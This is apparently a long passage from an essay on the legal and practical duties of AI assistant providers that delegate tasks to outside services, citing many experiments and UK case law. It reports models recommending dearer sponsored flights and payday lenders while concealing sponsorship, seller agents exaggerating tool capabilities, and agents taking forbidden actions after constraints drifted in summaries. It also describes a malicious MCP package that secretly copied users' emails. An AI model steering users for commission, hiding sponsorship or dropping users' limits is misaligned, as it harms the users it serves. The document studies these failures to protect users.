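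Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *BiasBusters*, where they found that promotional wording had little consistent influence and that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the description matched the request. However, they studied the wording that 50 real services happened to use, and the features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation in the models' choices. Adding praise to the description of one of two identical tools better isolates the effect of praise.

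In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested five models by changing one part of a tool's listing at a time, with the models' extended reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Changes to the required inputs had the largest and most consistent effect. When an email tool called its recipient field "recipient_id" rather than "to", models picked it over an otherwise identical tool only 1% to 10% of the time. This is partly reasonable, because a field with that name might not accept an ordinary email address. When the user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool could do it, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second in the list. The models seem to choose sensibly when a request clearly rules out one of the tools, and to rely on small details when it doesn't.

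### List order and first offers

A tool's place in the list can affect whether a model chooses it. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Wang found a gap of 72 points for both GPT-5.4 models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second tool more often in an earlier, exploratory experiment.

Blankenstein and colleagues measured this kind of favouritism across seven models, using ten groups of five interchangeable services. Their score is half the sum of the differences between each service's actual share of the choices and an equal share:

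bias = ½ × Σ |actual share − 1/K|, where K is the number of services.

If a model chose one of five services 52% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time, its score would be 0.32, because 32% of its choices would have to move to make the shares equal. One score was calculated for services and another for list positions, and the averages of the two ran from 0.25 to 0.38.

One proposed remedy is to have a small model filter out the services that cannot do the task and then pick one of the rest at random. The filter almost never let an unsuitable service through, although it dropped about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to the sellers and does not disadvantage the user if the services are interchangeable, but it is a poor way to choose between a solvent booking company and a failing one.

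Position also affects which products AI models choose in online stores. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that showed eight products at a time and shuffled their positions, prices, ratings and badges. They estimate that a product Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so a provider that had tested the old version would have needed to retest.

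The order in which offers arrive may be a bigger problem for users than the order of a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistants searched for restaurants or contractors, talked to the businesses' own AI agents and paid for an offer. When three offers arrived one after another, the models took the first one 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. A business could gain far more by answering quickly than by charging less.

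When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to customers (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer experiments on descriptions and lists don't cover offers that arrive one by one. Still, the provider's application can easily fix the problem by withholding the payment tool until the assistant has several offers to compare.

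### Comparing prices and ratings

An assistant that sees two prices does not always pick the lower one. When Allouah and colleagues made one product slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 28.7% of the time. Errors became much rarer as the differences grew. The $560 room was 12.5% cheaper than the one the user got, so a model that had both prices would probably have noticed. If the assistant paid $640 anyway, the more likely explanation is that nobody compared the two prices.

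But a good sales line can also outweigh a price difference. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much by adding one sentence to a product's description and raising its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six claims and framings each won at least 95% of the choices, but the price increase needed to cancel them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The extra $80 for the hotel room is 14.3% of $560, so the strongest of these would have outweighed it. The test used headphones and coffee machines, and mostly models of the GPT-4o generation, so the figures for hotel rooms and current models could be quite different.

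Instructions help somewhat. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance, and still only 70% of the time when told to put price first. Ordinary code can sort a list by price without mistakes, so a provider has little excuse for leaving the sorting to the model.

Ratings and badges are better evidence than a seller's description because someone else supplies them. In Allouah and colleagues' store, an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance from 10% to 8% or 9%. Both reactions seem reasonable if the platform awards its badges honestly. A seller can also put fake awards and reviews in its description. Bansal and colleagues found that these mostly did not sway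 GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o and some smaller models sent more money to the businesses that used them.

### Good models with bad information

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of recent, full-sized models in *Toolflation*. They took ten real tools that advertised Amazon data and ten that advertised Instagram data, and ran each tool on 30 products or accounts to find out what it could deliver. Two assistants, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, then had to choose a tool for each of 360 questions per platform, using only the tools' descriptions.

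Using the vendors' own descriptions, the assistants chose a tool that could answer 87% to 89% of the Amazon questions, compared with 28% for random choice and 98% for perfect choice. Neither assistant ever chose a nearly useless tool. These results are clearly better than those from 2025, but the tools here differed a great deal, while many of the earlier tests used identical ones.

Tang and colleagues then had AI agents rewrite the descriptions over 19 rounds, telling them only to get their tools chosen more often. They tried five different models as sellers, and all five came to exaggerate what their tools could do. With four of them the exaggeration was mild, and the assistants choosing tools did about as well as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied each other's claims until the descriptions were nearly the same. Success on Amazon questions fell to about 30%, and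 the assistants mostly chose whichever tool was listed first.

The buyers were as able to choose as before, but they had lost the information that separated a good tool from a useless one. The experiment deliberately hid prices, reviews and company names, so a real assistant would have more information, but only if somebody gives it access. This can happen even when the sellers are honest. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that an AI agent may overstate what it can do because it is wrong about its own abilities.

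A provider also can't count on the assistant to notice a bad choice afterwards. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong tool results. On average, the models accepted more than a third of the wrong results from each kind of tool, and 68% of those from web search.

### The fake Postmark server

Postmark delivers email for other businesses. In September 2025, npm, a public software registry, carried a package called "postmark-mcp" that let AI assistants send email through Postmark. The name looked official, but according to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company had nothing to do with the package. The first 15 versions seemed harmless, but version 1.0.16 began secretly sending copies of users' emails to an outside server.

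ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) attributes the package's September 15 upload to a named individual developer and dates the harmful version to September 17. The Stack's *postmark mcp dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reports that the package disappeared from npm after the security firm Koi contacted the developer. Anyone who had installed it still had to remove it and replace any passwords or keys that might have leaked.

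Anyone who checked who had published the package could have spotted the problem on the first day. It carried Postmark's name but came from someone else's account, and Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm. Checking the company's website or emailing its support desk might have been enough to find this out.

Most other checks would have helped less. A test email would have arrived as expected. The fifteen earlier versions had caused no trouble, but if ThaiCERT's dates are right, they covered only two days. A public warning list would not have helped at first either. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, is dated September 26, nine days after the harmful version came out.

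Checking the service once would also not have been enough in this case. Someone could have read all the code in version 1.0.15, found nothing wrong and still received version 1.0.16 through an automatic update. British trustees have to keep their agents under review for a similar reason. An assistant's provider can do this with fairly little effort by freezing the version it has checked and checking each new one before accepting it. That works for software the provider installs itself, but a service running on another company's computers can change without any visible new version.

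In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded another case, in which a package impersonated the official MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database.

### How much checking is reasonable

No provider can investigate every service as thoroughly as a bank investigates a borrower, and users would not want to pay for it. A simple way to set the limit is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it should prevent. A check is due when

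C < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where C is the cost of the check, p₀ is the probability of failure without it, p₁ is the probability with it, and L is the loss if the service fails. American lawyers know a similar formula from Judge Learned Hand, who used it in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board.

Suppose 2% of bookings through companies like the one in the example fail, and checking a company's accounts and complaints before using it would cut this to 0.5%. The failure cost the user $700, so the check is worth (0.02 − 0.005) × $700, or $10.50, and the provider should make it if it costs less than that. For a $5 task such as translating a menu, the same reduction in risk is worth 7.5 cents. Fifteen minutes of a clerk's time might cost less than $10.50, but only an automated lookup could cost less than 7.5 cents.

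Each further check should be judged by how much more it reduces the risk. If a second check reduced the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, it would be worth only 70 cents on the hotel booking. The formula also applies to price comparisons. If one search in five found an equivalent room for $80 less, a search would be worth $16 on average, far more than an automated search costs.

Sometimes reducing the size of a possible loss is cheaper than reducing its probability. If the user could pay the hotel on arrival, the booking company's finances would hardly matter, and no one would need to spend $10.50 checking them.

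The rule has serious gaps, most obviously that nobody knows the probabilities, particularly for a new service. The 2% in the example is an assumption, and a provider that wanted to avoid checking could assume 0.2% instead, which would make even a perfect check worth only $1.40. A provider can make a better estimate if it keeps records of earlier bookings, and it should not benefit from choosing not to keep them.

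The formula also doesn't account for who pays. The provider pays for the check, but its terms of use leave most of the loss with the user. A provider that counted only its own costs would therefore check too little, even if it applied the formula correctly. The formula works as a standard of care only if the provider counts the user's $700 as its own.

Some losses are hard to put into dollars. The booking company also had the user's passport details, and the people who installed the fake Postmark package lost control of their private correspondence. A missed flight may cost $410, but the traveler may also lose the chance to see a dying parent. Leaving these losses out makes L too small, so the rule should set a minimum amount of checking for services that receive sensitive information, however cheap the task.

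Checks can also exclude good companies. A rule against using booking companies less than two years old would avoid some failures, but it would also exclude honest new ones that might have offered the $560 room. C should include that lost saving and the time the check takes.

### Vetting services once for all users

Some facts about a company are the same for every user, such as whether it exists, who owns it and whether it can pay its debts. It would be wasteful for a million assistants to check these facts separately, and worse to expect a million users to do it. Yet OpenAI's terms leave these checks to users. A user booking one hotel room has the least information and the least reason to spend an afternoon on research.

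A provider can spread the cost of vetting a service across many users. Suppose a proper investigation of a booking company costs $2,000 and reduces the risk as much as in the example. That is too much to spend on one $700 booking, but the investigation saves an expected $10.50 per booking, so it pays for itself after 191 bookings. For $5 tasks, breaking even would take nearly 27,000 tasks. A provider with millions of users should therefore vet the services that handle a lot of money, and could leave rarely used translation tools to automated checks.

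Unlike any single user, the provider also has the records of earlier tool calls, so it can find out how often a service returned an error or failed to deliver a booking. Some failures appear only later, such as when a guest arrives at a hotel with no room, so the records are much more useful if the provider asks users what happened.

Registries could make it easier to choose a suitable service. Wang recommends that they show abilities and limits in separate fields, keep sales text away from the model and shuffle the order of the tools. For tasks with a numeric limit, separate fields without sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Tang and colleagues want platforms to publish what each tool returned when run, alongside its description. This would address the problem more directly, because putting claims in separate fields doesn't correct false ones.

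Generating a tool's description from its code is another way to keep the seller from controlling the wording. When *TRUSTDESC* (2026) tried this, models chose tools that lacked their security checks 32.5% to 45.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The improvement is modest, and the method needs the code, which a hotel booking company is unlikely to share and which would not reveal the company's debts anyway. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes a shared layer above MCP and A2A that records reputations and verifies claims, which might help with services that nobody can inspect.

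Vetting by the provider has its own risks. If it wrongly approves a booking company, thousands of users could lose money at once, whereas separate choices would have spread out the losses. Deciding which services reach users also gives the provider power over sellers, and it may be tempted to apply lower standards to those that pay it commission. Publishing the criteria would help with both problems, since outsiders could point out mistakes and rejected companies could see what they had to fix.

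A provider's approval of a service doesn't show that it suits a particular user. A sound booking company may have no wheelchair-accessible rooms or may charge $80 too much. It makes sense for the provider to check identity, security, solvency and past performance, and to repeat those checks when something changes. The assistant can then compare the approved services on price, terms and fit with the user's needs each time it delegates. New companies could start with bookings that guests pay for at the hotel, and handle users' money once they have a record of booking rooms that were available when guests arrived.

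## Loyalty when the provider gains from the choice of service

An assistant can pick a competent booking company, stay within the budget and still act against its user's interests. In the hotel example, the room cost $640, an equivalent one was on sale for $560, and the provider earned a $50 commission. Missing the cheaper room through a poor search would be a failure of care. But if the assistant found both rooms and chose the more expensive one for the commission, it failed in loyalty, and a better search would not have helped.

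Even if $640 had been the lowest price anywhere, an agent who took the $50 without the user's consent would still have to hand it over.

### The no-profit rule

In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, a 2025 case about car loans, the UK Supreme Court restated the rule that fiduciaries may not profit from their position unless the principal gives fully informed consent. The rule has been settled since at least the early eighteenth century, and it is strict so as to keep fiduciaries away from temptation. Even an agent who takes a commission openly must give it up if the principal never agreed to it.

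*Hovenden v Millhoff*, decided around 1900, shows how little the principal has to prove. A cigar seller secretly paid a customer's buyers 2.5% of the value of their orders, or £700 on purchases of £28,000. The jury found that the prices were fair and awarded the customer a farthing, but on appeal the customer recovered the whole £700. One judge reasoned that a seller who could afford to pay the buyers £700 would have accepted £700 less for the goods.

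If the provider is the user's agent and never obtained informed consent, the user in the hotel example could claim the $50 without proving anything about hotel prices, or could prove that an equivalent room cost $560 and claim the $80 loss. The Supreme Court endorsed an earlier ruling that a principal cannot recover both, so the user could get at most $80. If the provider had already paid the user the $50, the remaining loss would be $30.

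The company that paid the commission may also be liable if it knew the provider was acting for the user. In claims against the payer, courts assume that a secret commission raised the price by at least the amount of the commission, which would put the true price of the room at $590 or less. That claim is worth little here because the booking company is insolvent.

Few people would go to court over $50, and most would never learn that the provider had received it. A provider that took $50 on each of a million bookings could therefore keep most of the $50 million, even though the law forbids it.

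### Ways a provider can gain

Commissions are the simplest way a provider can gain from the choice of service. Some other gains involve no obvious sum that the provider could hand over.

| Source of gain | What the provider is tempted to do | What it would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Prefer services that pay, or that pay more | The commission |
| Advertising | Put sponsors on the shortlist | The ad fee, if anyone can link it to the booking |
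| Checkout fee | Prefer sellers that use its payment system | The fee |
| Ownership of the service | Prefer its own service to a rival's | The profit on the sale |
| Data | Prefer services that send back useful records | Something very hard to value |

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that hotels and airlines pay online travel agents different commission rates, which gives an agent a reason to favour those that pay more. A uniform rate would still give the provider a reason to favour more expensive bookings. At 10%, the provider would earn $64 from the $640 room and $56 from the $560 room.

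ChatGPT now carries advertising, which *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fundamental shift in its relationship with users. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the answer and separate from it. This is fairly harmless to someone reading the answer if the ads don't affect the model's choices. But an ad below the answer is worth little to advertisers when the assistant does the buying and nobody is looking at the screen, so they will have more reason to pay for influence over the choice itself.

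Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, has a more obvious conflict, since it recommends products in Amazon's own store. Wu and colleagues group it with the assistants of Expedia, Trip.com and Booking.com, which also have to balance helping customers against making sales. Customers probably expect this conflict in a shop's assistant, but they have less reason to expect it in a general assistant they have asked to search the whole market.

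Outside services can also put ads in the replies they send to an assistant. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 MCP endpoints (the addresses where assistants reach outside services) that anyone could query. Only 579, or 0.57%, showed evidence of ads. This is a minimum, because the researchers could not examine services that require a login. Most ads with an identifiable source came from the services' own operators, typically as affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on a sale. The ads also changed with the user's purpose. When a query about a topic became a query about buying something, the two sets of ads overlapped much less.

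The provider earns nothing from these ads, so it has not broken the no-profit rule. But its assistant may pass on a paid recommendation as if it were a neutral search result, and choosing a service with care includes checking for this.

### Models with instructions to favour sponsors

Wu and colleagues tested what models do when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. They told 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, prioritising airlines that paid the company commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. They randomised which airlines were sponsors, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

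Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative, often without saying it was sponsored. In a third test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising an alternative | Recommended a payday lender |
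|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | About 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 protected users best when it chose the service, but it almost never told them that an alternative was sponsored. Grok disclosed sponsorship more often but protected users less well when it chose. A provider that tested only one of these behaviours could easily misjudge its model.

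The experiment also varied the commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted the models' choices to a formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c − s)/w + γ × r × s)

Here c is the price of the cheaper flight, s the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The parameter α is a model's general readiness to recommend sponsors, β its sensitivity to the user's extra cost and γ its sensitivity to the company's commission. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, compared with 0.81 and 0.35 for GPT-5.1. Most models responded more consistently to the user's cost than to the commission. The company's request seems to have mattered more than the size of its commission.

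Even so, when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. They also recommended sponsored flights more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). An agent owes a rich principal the same loyalty as a poor one, even if this difference may look considerate.

Telling the model to serve only the customer helped in most cases, though many models still recommended some sponsored flights. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly went against this instruction, often recommending sponsored flights more than 90% of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better, but a provider would have to test the instruction before relying on it.

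Users may have a simpler remedy, which is to ask for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and added a user request for such a table, about thirty tokens long. The request removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models, but it did not solve the problem of harmful products such as payday loans. The models evidently had the information they needed for a fair comparison. A provider could have its application request the table every time, but it has no reason to do so if it wants the commission.

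Real shoppers are also easy to steer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. When a chatbot put them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, and when the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did.

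The five models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did not differ significantly, while those in Wu and colleagues' experiment differed greatly. This is probably because Salvi and colleagues directly ordered their models to persuade, while Wu and colleagues left theirs some choice. If so, using a more scrupulous model does little to protect users from a provider that gives it firm instructions.

Liu's *TourMart* offers a way to measure steering in a particular travel assistant. It gives the same simulated traveller the same package twice, once with a sales message from a model that knows about the commission and once with a plain description. In 143 close decisions, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model playing the traveller and 3.5 with another. These numbers are weak evidence about real customers, because both travellers were small language models and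 Liu chose cases that could go either way. But a provider could apply the same method to its own bookings by replaying requests without the commission information and counting how often the choice changes.

### Why helpfulness is not loyalty

Before most of these experiments, Riedl and Desai argued in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer science had not developed enough theory about loyalty. AI developers largely train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The assistant has helped the user by staying within budget, has done no apparent harm, and need not have said anything false. A human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty.

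They trace part of the problem to the order in which models follow instructions. OpenAI's guidelines from February 2025 put the company's own instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. This order makes sense for a shop's chatbot, which can decline to discuss a competitor's products. In a user's shopping assistant, it lets a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers override the user's wish for a low price.

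In another of their examples, the assistant pays more because the seller promises to help end animal cruelty, a cause the model was trained to value. Nobody takes a commission, so there is no profit to recover under the no-profit rule, even though the assistant has spent the user's money on somebody else's priorities.

Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the user except where this would break the law. Such training would help with the animal-cruelty example and with weak suggestions like those in the flight experiment. It would not stop a provider from filtering the cheaper room out of the search results before they reach the model, so even a loyal model could book the room that pays the provider.

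The later experiments have partly filled the gap that Riedl and Desai identified, but they mostly measure whether the user pays more or chooses a sponsored product. If the user got the cheapest room and the provider took $50 on the booking without telling them, none of these experiments would record a failure.

### Car dealers and single-minded loyalty

*Hopcraft* is the most serious obstacle to applying the no-profit rule to providers, at least in the UK. In that case, car dealers arranged loans for their customers and received commissions from the lenders. The customers knew about the commissions only in part or not at all. The Court of Appeal found for the customers. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that decision on the bribery and fiduciary duty claims because the dealers were not fiduciaries.

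The court held that a fiduciary duty depends on an undertaking of single-minded loyalty, which a person may give expressly or through their conduct. A customer's trust in that person, dependence on them or willingness to follow their advice isn't enough. People trust a plumber to do a good job, but that doesn't make the plumber a fiduciary, and a wine waiter who recommends a bottle has not promised to ignore the restaurant's profits. The dealer was plainly trying to sell a car, and arranging credit was part of making the sale. It gave no assurance that it would set its own interests aside, and it had no authority to commit the customer to a loan. Legislation treated it as the lender's agent in the negotiations. The court said that even a dealer who offered to find the customer the best deal would not be promising to act selflessly.

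The agency-law scholar Peter Watts finds both the argument from single-minded loyalty and the comparison with a wine waiter unconvincing. His objection to the waiter comparison is reasonable, because diners know that the restaurant sells the wine, but a borrower may not know that a lender is paying the dealer to recommend that lender.

One customer, Johnson, still won under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets courts reopen unfair credit agreements. The lender paid the dealer a commission of 25% of the amount he borrowed. His documents said that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders, but did not reveal that this lender had a right of first refusal. The court awarded him the commission plus interest. Whayman (2026), in *The Motor Finance Litigation Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*, argues that the Act has taken over this role from fiduciary law. However, the Act's test applies to credit agreements,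 so it does not help someone who booked a hotel room without borrowing.

A provider would want to compare itself to the car dealer. It is a business, its users know that it wants to make money, and it does not promise loyalty in its terms. The court also warned against reading fiduciary duties too readily into commercial contracts.

But the assistant in the hotel example differs from the dealer in important ways. The provider isn't selling the room, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect that the provider has a stake in which room the assistant picks. The assistant also chooses the room and spends the user's money, rather than just introducing the user to a seller. This is close to the discretion over another person's affairs that the court treated as typical of a fiduciary. If the provider is the user's agent, their relationship falls into an established fiduciary category, though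 the court added that the contract and the commercial setting determine the extent of an agent's duties.

An energy broker, who finds a supplier for a business, may be a closer comparison than a car dealer. Webb's *The impact of Hopcraft in practice* describes how Expert Tooling, a broker's customer, lost a claim over commission paid to the broker. After *Hopcraft* rejected the idea of "half-secret" commissions, where the customer is only partly informed about the commission, Expert Tooling's appeal succeeded by consent. The result is weak authority because the parties agreed to it, but it suggests that *Hopcraft* has not made commissions safe for every intermediary.

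Amazon's Rufus is a dealer, as an airline's own booking assistant would be. A general assistant that only lists hotels falls between a dealer and an assistant that chooses and pays for a service on the user's behalf. The argument for loyalty is strongest for the assistant that chooses and pays, and it would be stronger still if the provider accepted fiduciary duties in its terms, as a Stanford proposal recommends.

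### What disclosure can and cannot fix

How much an agent must disclose to obtain informed consent depends on the circumstances, but a line in the terms saying that the provider "may receive commission" would probably not be enough. In Johnson's case, the court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read and understand such terms, particularly when nothing drew attention to the relevant statements.

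On a normal booking site, a traveller who sees a "Sponsored" label can scroll down to the other hotels. An assistant may give only one recommendation, which, Liu observes, leaves nowhere to put the label. Even a user who knows that somebody paid for the result can't see what it displaced. For the hotel booking, a useful disclosure would include the $50 the provider earns on this room and the $560 price of an equivalent one. Hardly anyone who read that would agree to pay $640, so the main benefit of honest disclosure might be that it removes the provider's reason to make the disloyal choice.

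Ordinary labels are much less effective. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and marked each of those books as sponsored. The share choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When later asked which books the chatbot had promoted, participants in this group averaged only 35.1% accuracy.

The choice was low-stakes, and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so people had little reason to avoid them. People might pay more attention to an $80 difference, but only if they knew about it, and the label didn't show what they were giving up.

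Labels can also fail to reach the user. Only 9.3% of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found in outside services' replies carried an explicit sponsored label, and even those labels went to the model, which may omit them from its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a separate field in MCP results for the sponsor, the reason for the selection and the link's real destination, which the provider's application could show to the user whatever the model wrote. This is a sensible fix for ads from outside services, but it depends on their operators to declare the ads, and it would not reveal a provider's own commissions.

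### Banning payments or charging users

A ban on payments that depend on the assistant's choice would deal with the incentive directly. The user would not have to read anything, and the provider would have no reason to hide the cheaper room. But the banned payments would be hard to define. A provider that could not take commission might buy the booking company, or accept valuable data from it instead of cash. A ban would therefore also need to cover preference for the provider's own services, which is harder to detect than a payment.

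A milder version would let the provider accept commissions but require it to pass them on to the user. The $640 room would then cost $590 after the rebate. An assistant comparing final prices would still choose the $560 room, and the provider would gain nothing by steering it elsewhere.

Providers would have to replace the lost income, most obviously by charging users. In the hotel example, a fee could leave both sides better off. The provider earned $50 by making a choice that cost the user an extra $80. If the user had instead paid the provider $60 to find the $560 room, the user would have spent $620 in total, $20 less than they actually did, and the provider would have earned $10 more. They would have to agree on the fee before the search, because afterward only the provider knows about the cheaper room. The fee should not rise with the price of the room.

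Fees exclude people who can't afford them, whereas advertising can pay for a free service. Wu and colleagues reply that a free assistant may be worth much less to its users if it recommends worse products. Providers could fund different tasks in different ways. Ads next to an answer could pay for free searches, where the user still makes the decision. When the assistant spends the user's money, the provider could charge a flat fee and take nothing from sellers. The contract would have to prohibit payments from sellers, because a user who pays $20 a month otherwise has no guarantee that the provider isn't also collecting $50 from the booking company.

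## Instructing the service, limiting its data and checking its work

Even a provider that earns nothing from the choice of service can lose the user's money when its assistant hands over the task. The assistant may leave out the price limit when it instructs the booking company, or send the company the user's whole travel profile. It may also accept, without checking, the company's claim that it has paid the hotel. Choosing the company carefully doesn't excuse these mistakes. Under Swiss law, for example, an agent is expected to take care in instructing a substitute as well as in choosing one.

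### Passing on the user's limits

In the hotel example, just under $790 of the $1,200 budget remained for the room after the flight, so the booking agent needed that figure or a lower one. It also needed the city, the dates and any firm requirement, such as step-free access. The booking agent may then hand part of the job to another agent, and agents often write a new summary for the next one instead of forwarding the original request.

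Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how such summaries affect a firm condition. In each of 1,296 trials, a model first correctly recognised that a certain action required approval. The next step turned this finding into a summary, plan or note, and another model acted on it without seeing the full rules. When the note repeated the condition unchanged, no model broke it. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the notes had weakened or lost the condition, and the models took the forbidden action 31.9% of the time. In one example, the note still mentioned a missing security approval but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift", where a rule still appears in the text but no longer governs the action.

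These rates are weak evidence of how often limits disappear in ordinary use, because the tasks were synthetic and several versions of the test pushed the writer of the note towards weakening the condition. Models also differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning took one in 58.3% of trials.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found much less damage. Zeng passed a twelve-fact brief through six handovers and told the model to reissue it in full each time. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, while a very small one kept between 61% and 82%. Zeng also cites work by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and suggests that such losses occur when each stage has to transform the content instead of copying it. That explanation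 is plausible, but an assistant has to transform some of the content to turn a request for a trip into an order for a room.

The assistant can rewrite the task but copy the limits word for word into a separate part of the message. When Sun and colleagues restored the full condition to damaged notes, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. A full condition had four parts: the instruction to stop, what would lift it, who could lift it and what to do in the meantime. For the hotel, the assistant might write that the agent must not book a room above $700 without approval, that only the user can approve a higher price, and that the agent should send back the cheapest options if nothing qualifies.

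When several services share a budget, the assistant should divide it among them before delegating, because services that each stay within the full limit can still exceed it together. If a flight service and a hotel service each receive the same $1,200 limit, a $700 flight and an $800 room both comply, but the trip costs $1,500. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports that frontier models with planning tools and a budget rule still released travel plans over the limit in 15% to 30% of cases, though mostly by a small amount. Ordinary code should also add up the prices before anyone pays.

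Signed tokens whose permissions narrow at each handover, like Niyikiza's, can preserve a price limit even if an agent summarises the request carelessly. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes similar tokens for a traveller's budget. In its design, the agents for flights, hotels and restaurants only hold their reservations until the user has seen the whole plan, which would reveal a combined overspend before the bookings were confirmed. Tokens suit prices and dates, but they are not much use for a request like "somewhere quiet".

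### Article 28 of the GDPR

European data protection law already has a rule for passing on a task together with its duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 applies when a processor wants to bring in another.

The first processor needs the controller's written authorisation to engage another company. The authorisation can be specific to one company or general, but if it is general, the processor must tell the controller about any new company and give it a chance to object. The processor must bind the new company by contract to the same data protection obligations it has accepted itself, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the new company fails to meet them. A common-law agent who appoints a sub-agent is in much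 the same position, but article 28 also ensures that the controller's limits bind the new company.

An assistant's provider falls under these rules only if it is a processor. It probably is one if an employer buys the assistant for its staff and the provider uses their data only on the employer's instructions. Someone planning a holiday on a personal account is not a controller, because the GDPR does not regulate what people do for purely personal purposes. A provider that decides for itself how to use the traveller's data is a controller. Article 28 then covers companies that process data for the provider, such as its cloud host, but it gives the traveller no say in choosing them.

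Article 28 may not apply to the booking company, even on an employer's account. In an example from the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on controllers and processors, a travel agency sends customers' details to an airline and a hotel chain, and all three are separate controllers. A booking company that keeps its own customer records would probably be a separate controller too. The liability in article 28 also concerns data protection, so it would not help the user recover the $640.

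As a model, though, article 28 is much better for users than the arrangement in OpenAI's *Service terms*, under which OpenAI accepts no responsibility for data once an app has received it. Under article 28, a processor could not refuse responsibility to a controller for data held by another processor it had brought in. The article's general authorisation would also work well as a standing permission. A user could approve a list of booking companies, and the provider would have to announce any addition to the list before the assistant used it.

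### Sending only the data the service needs

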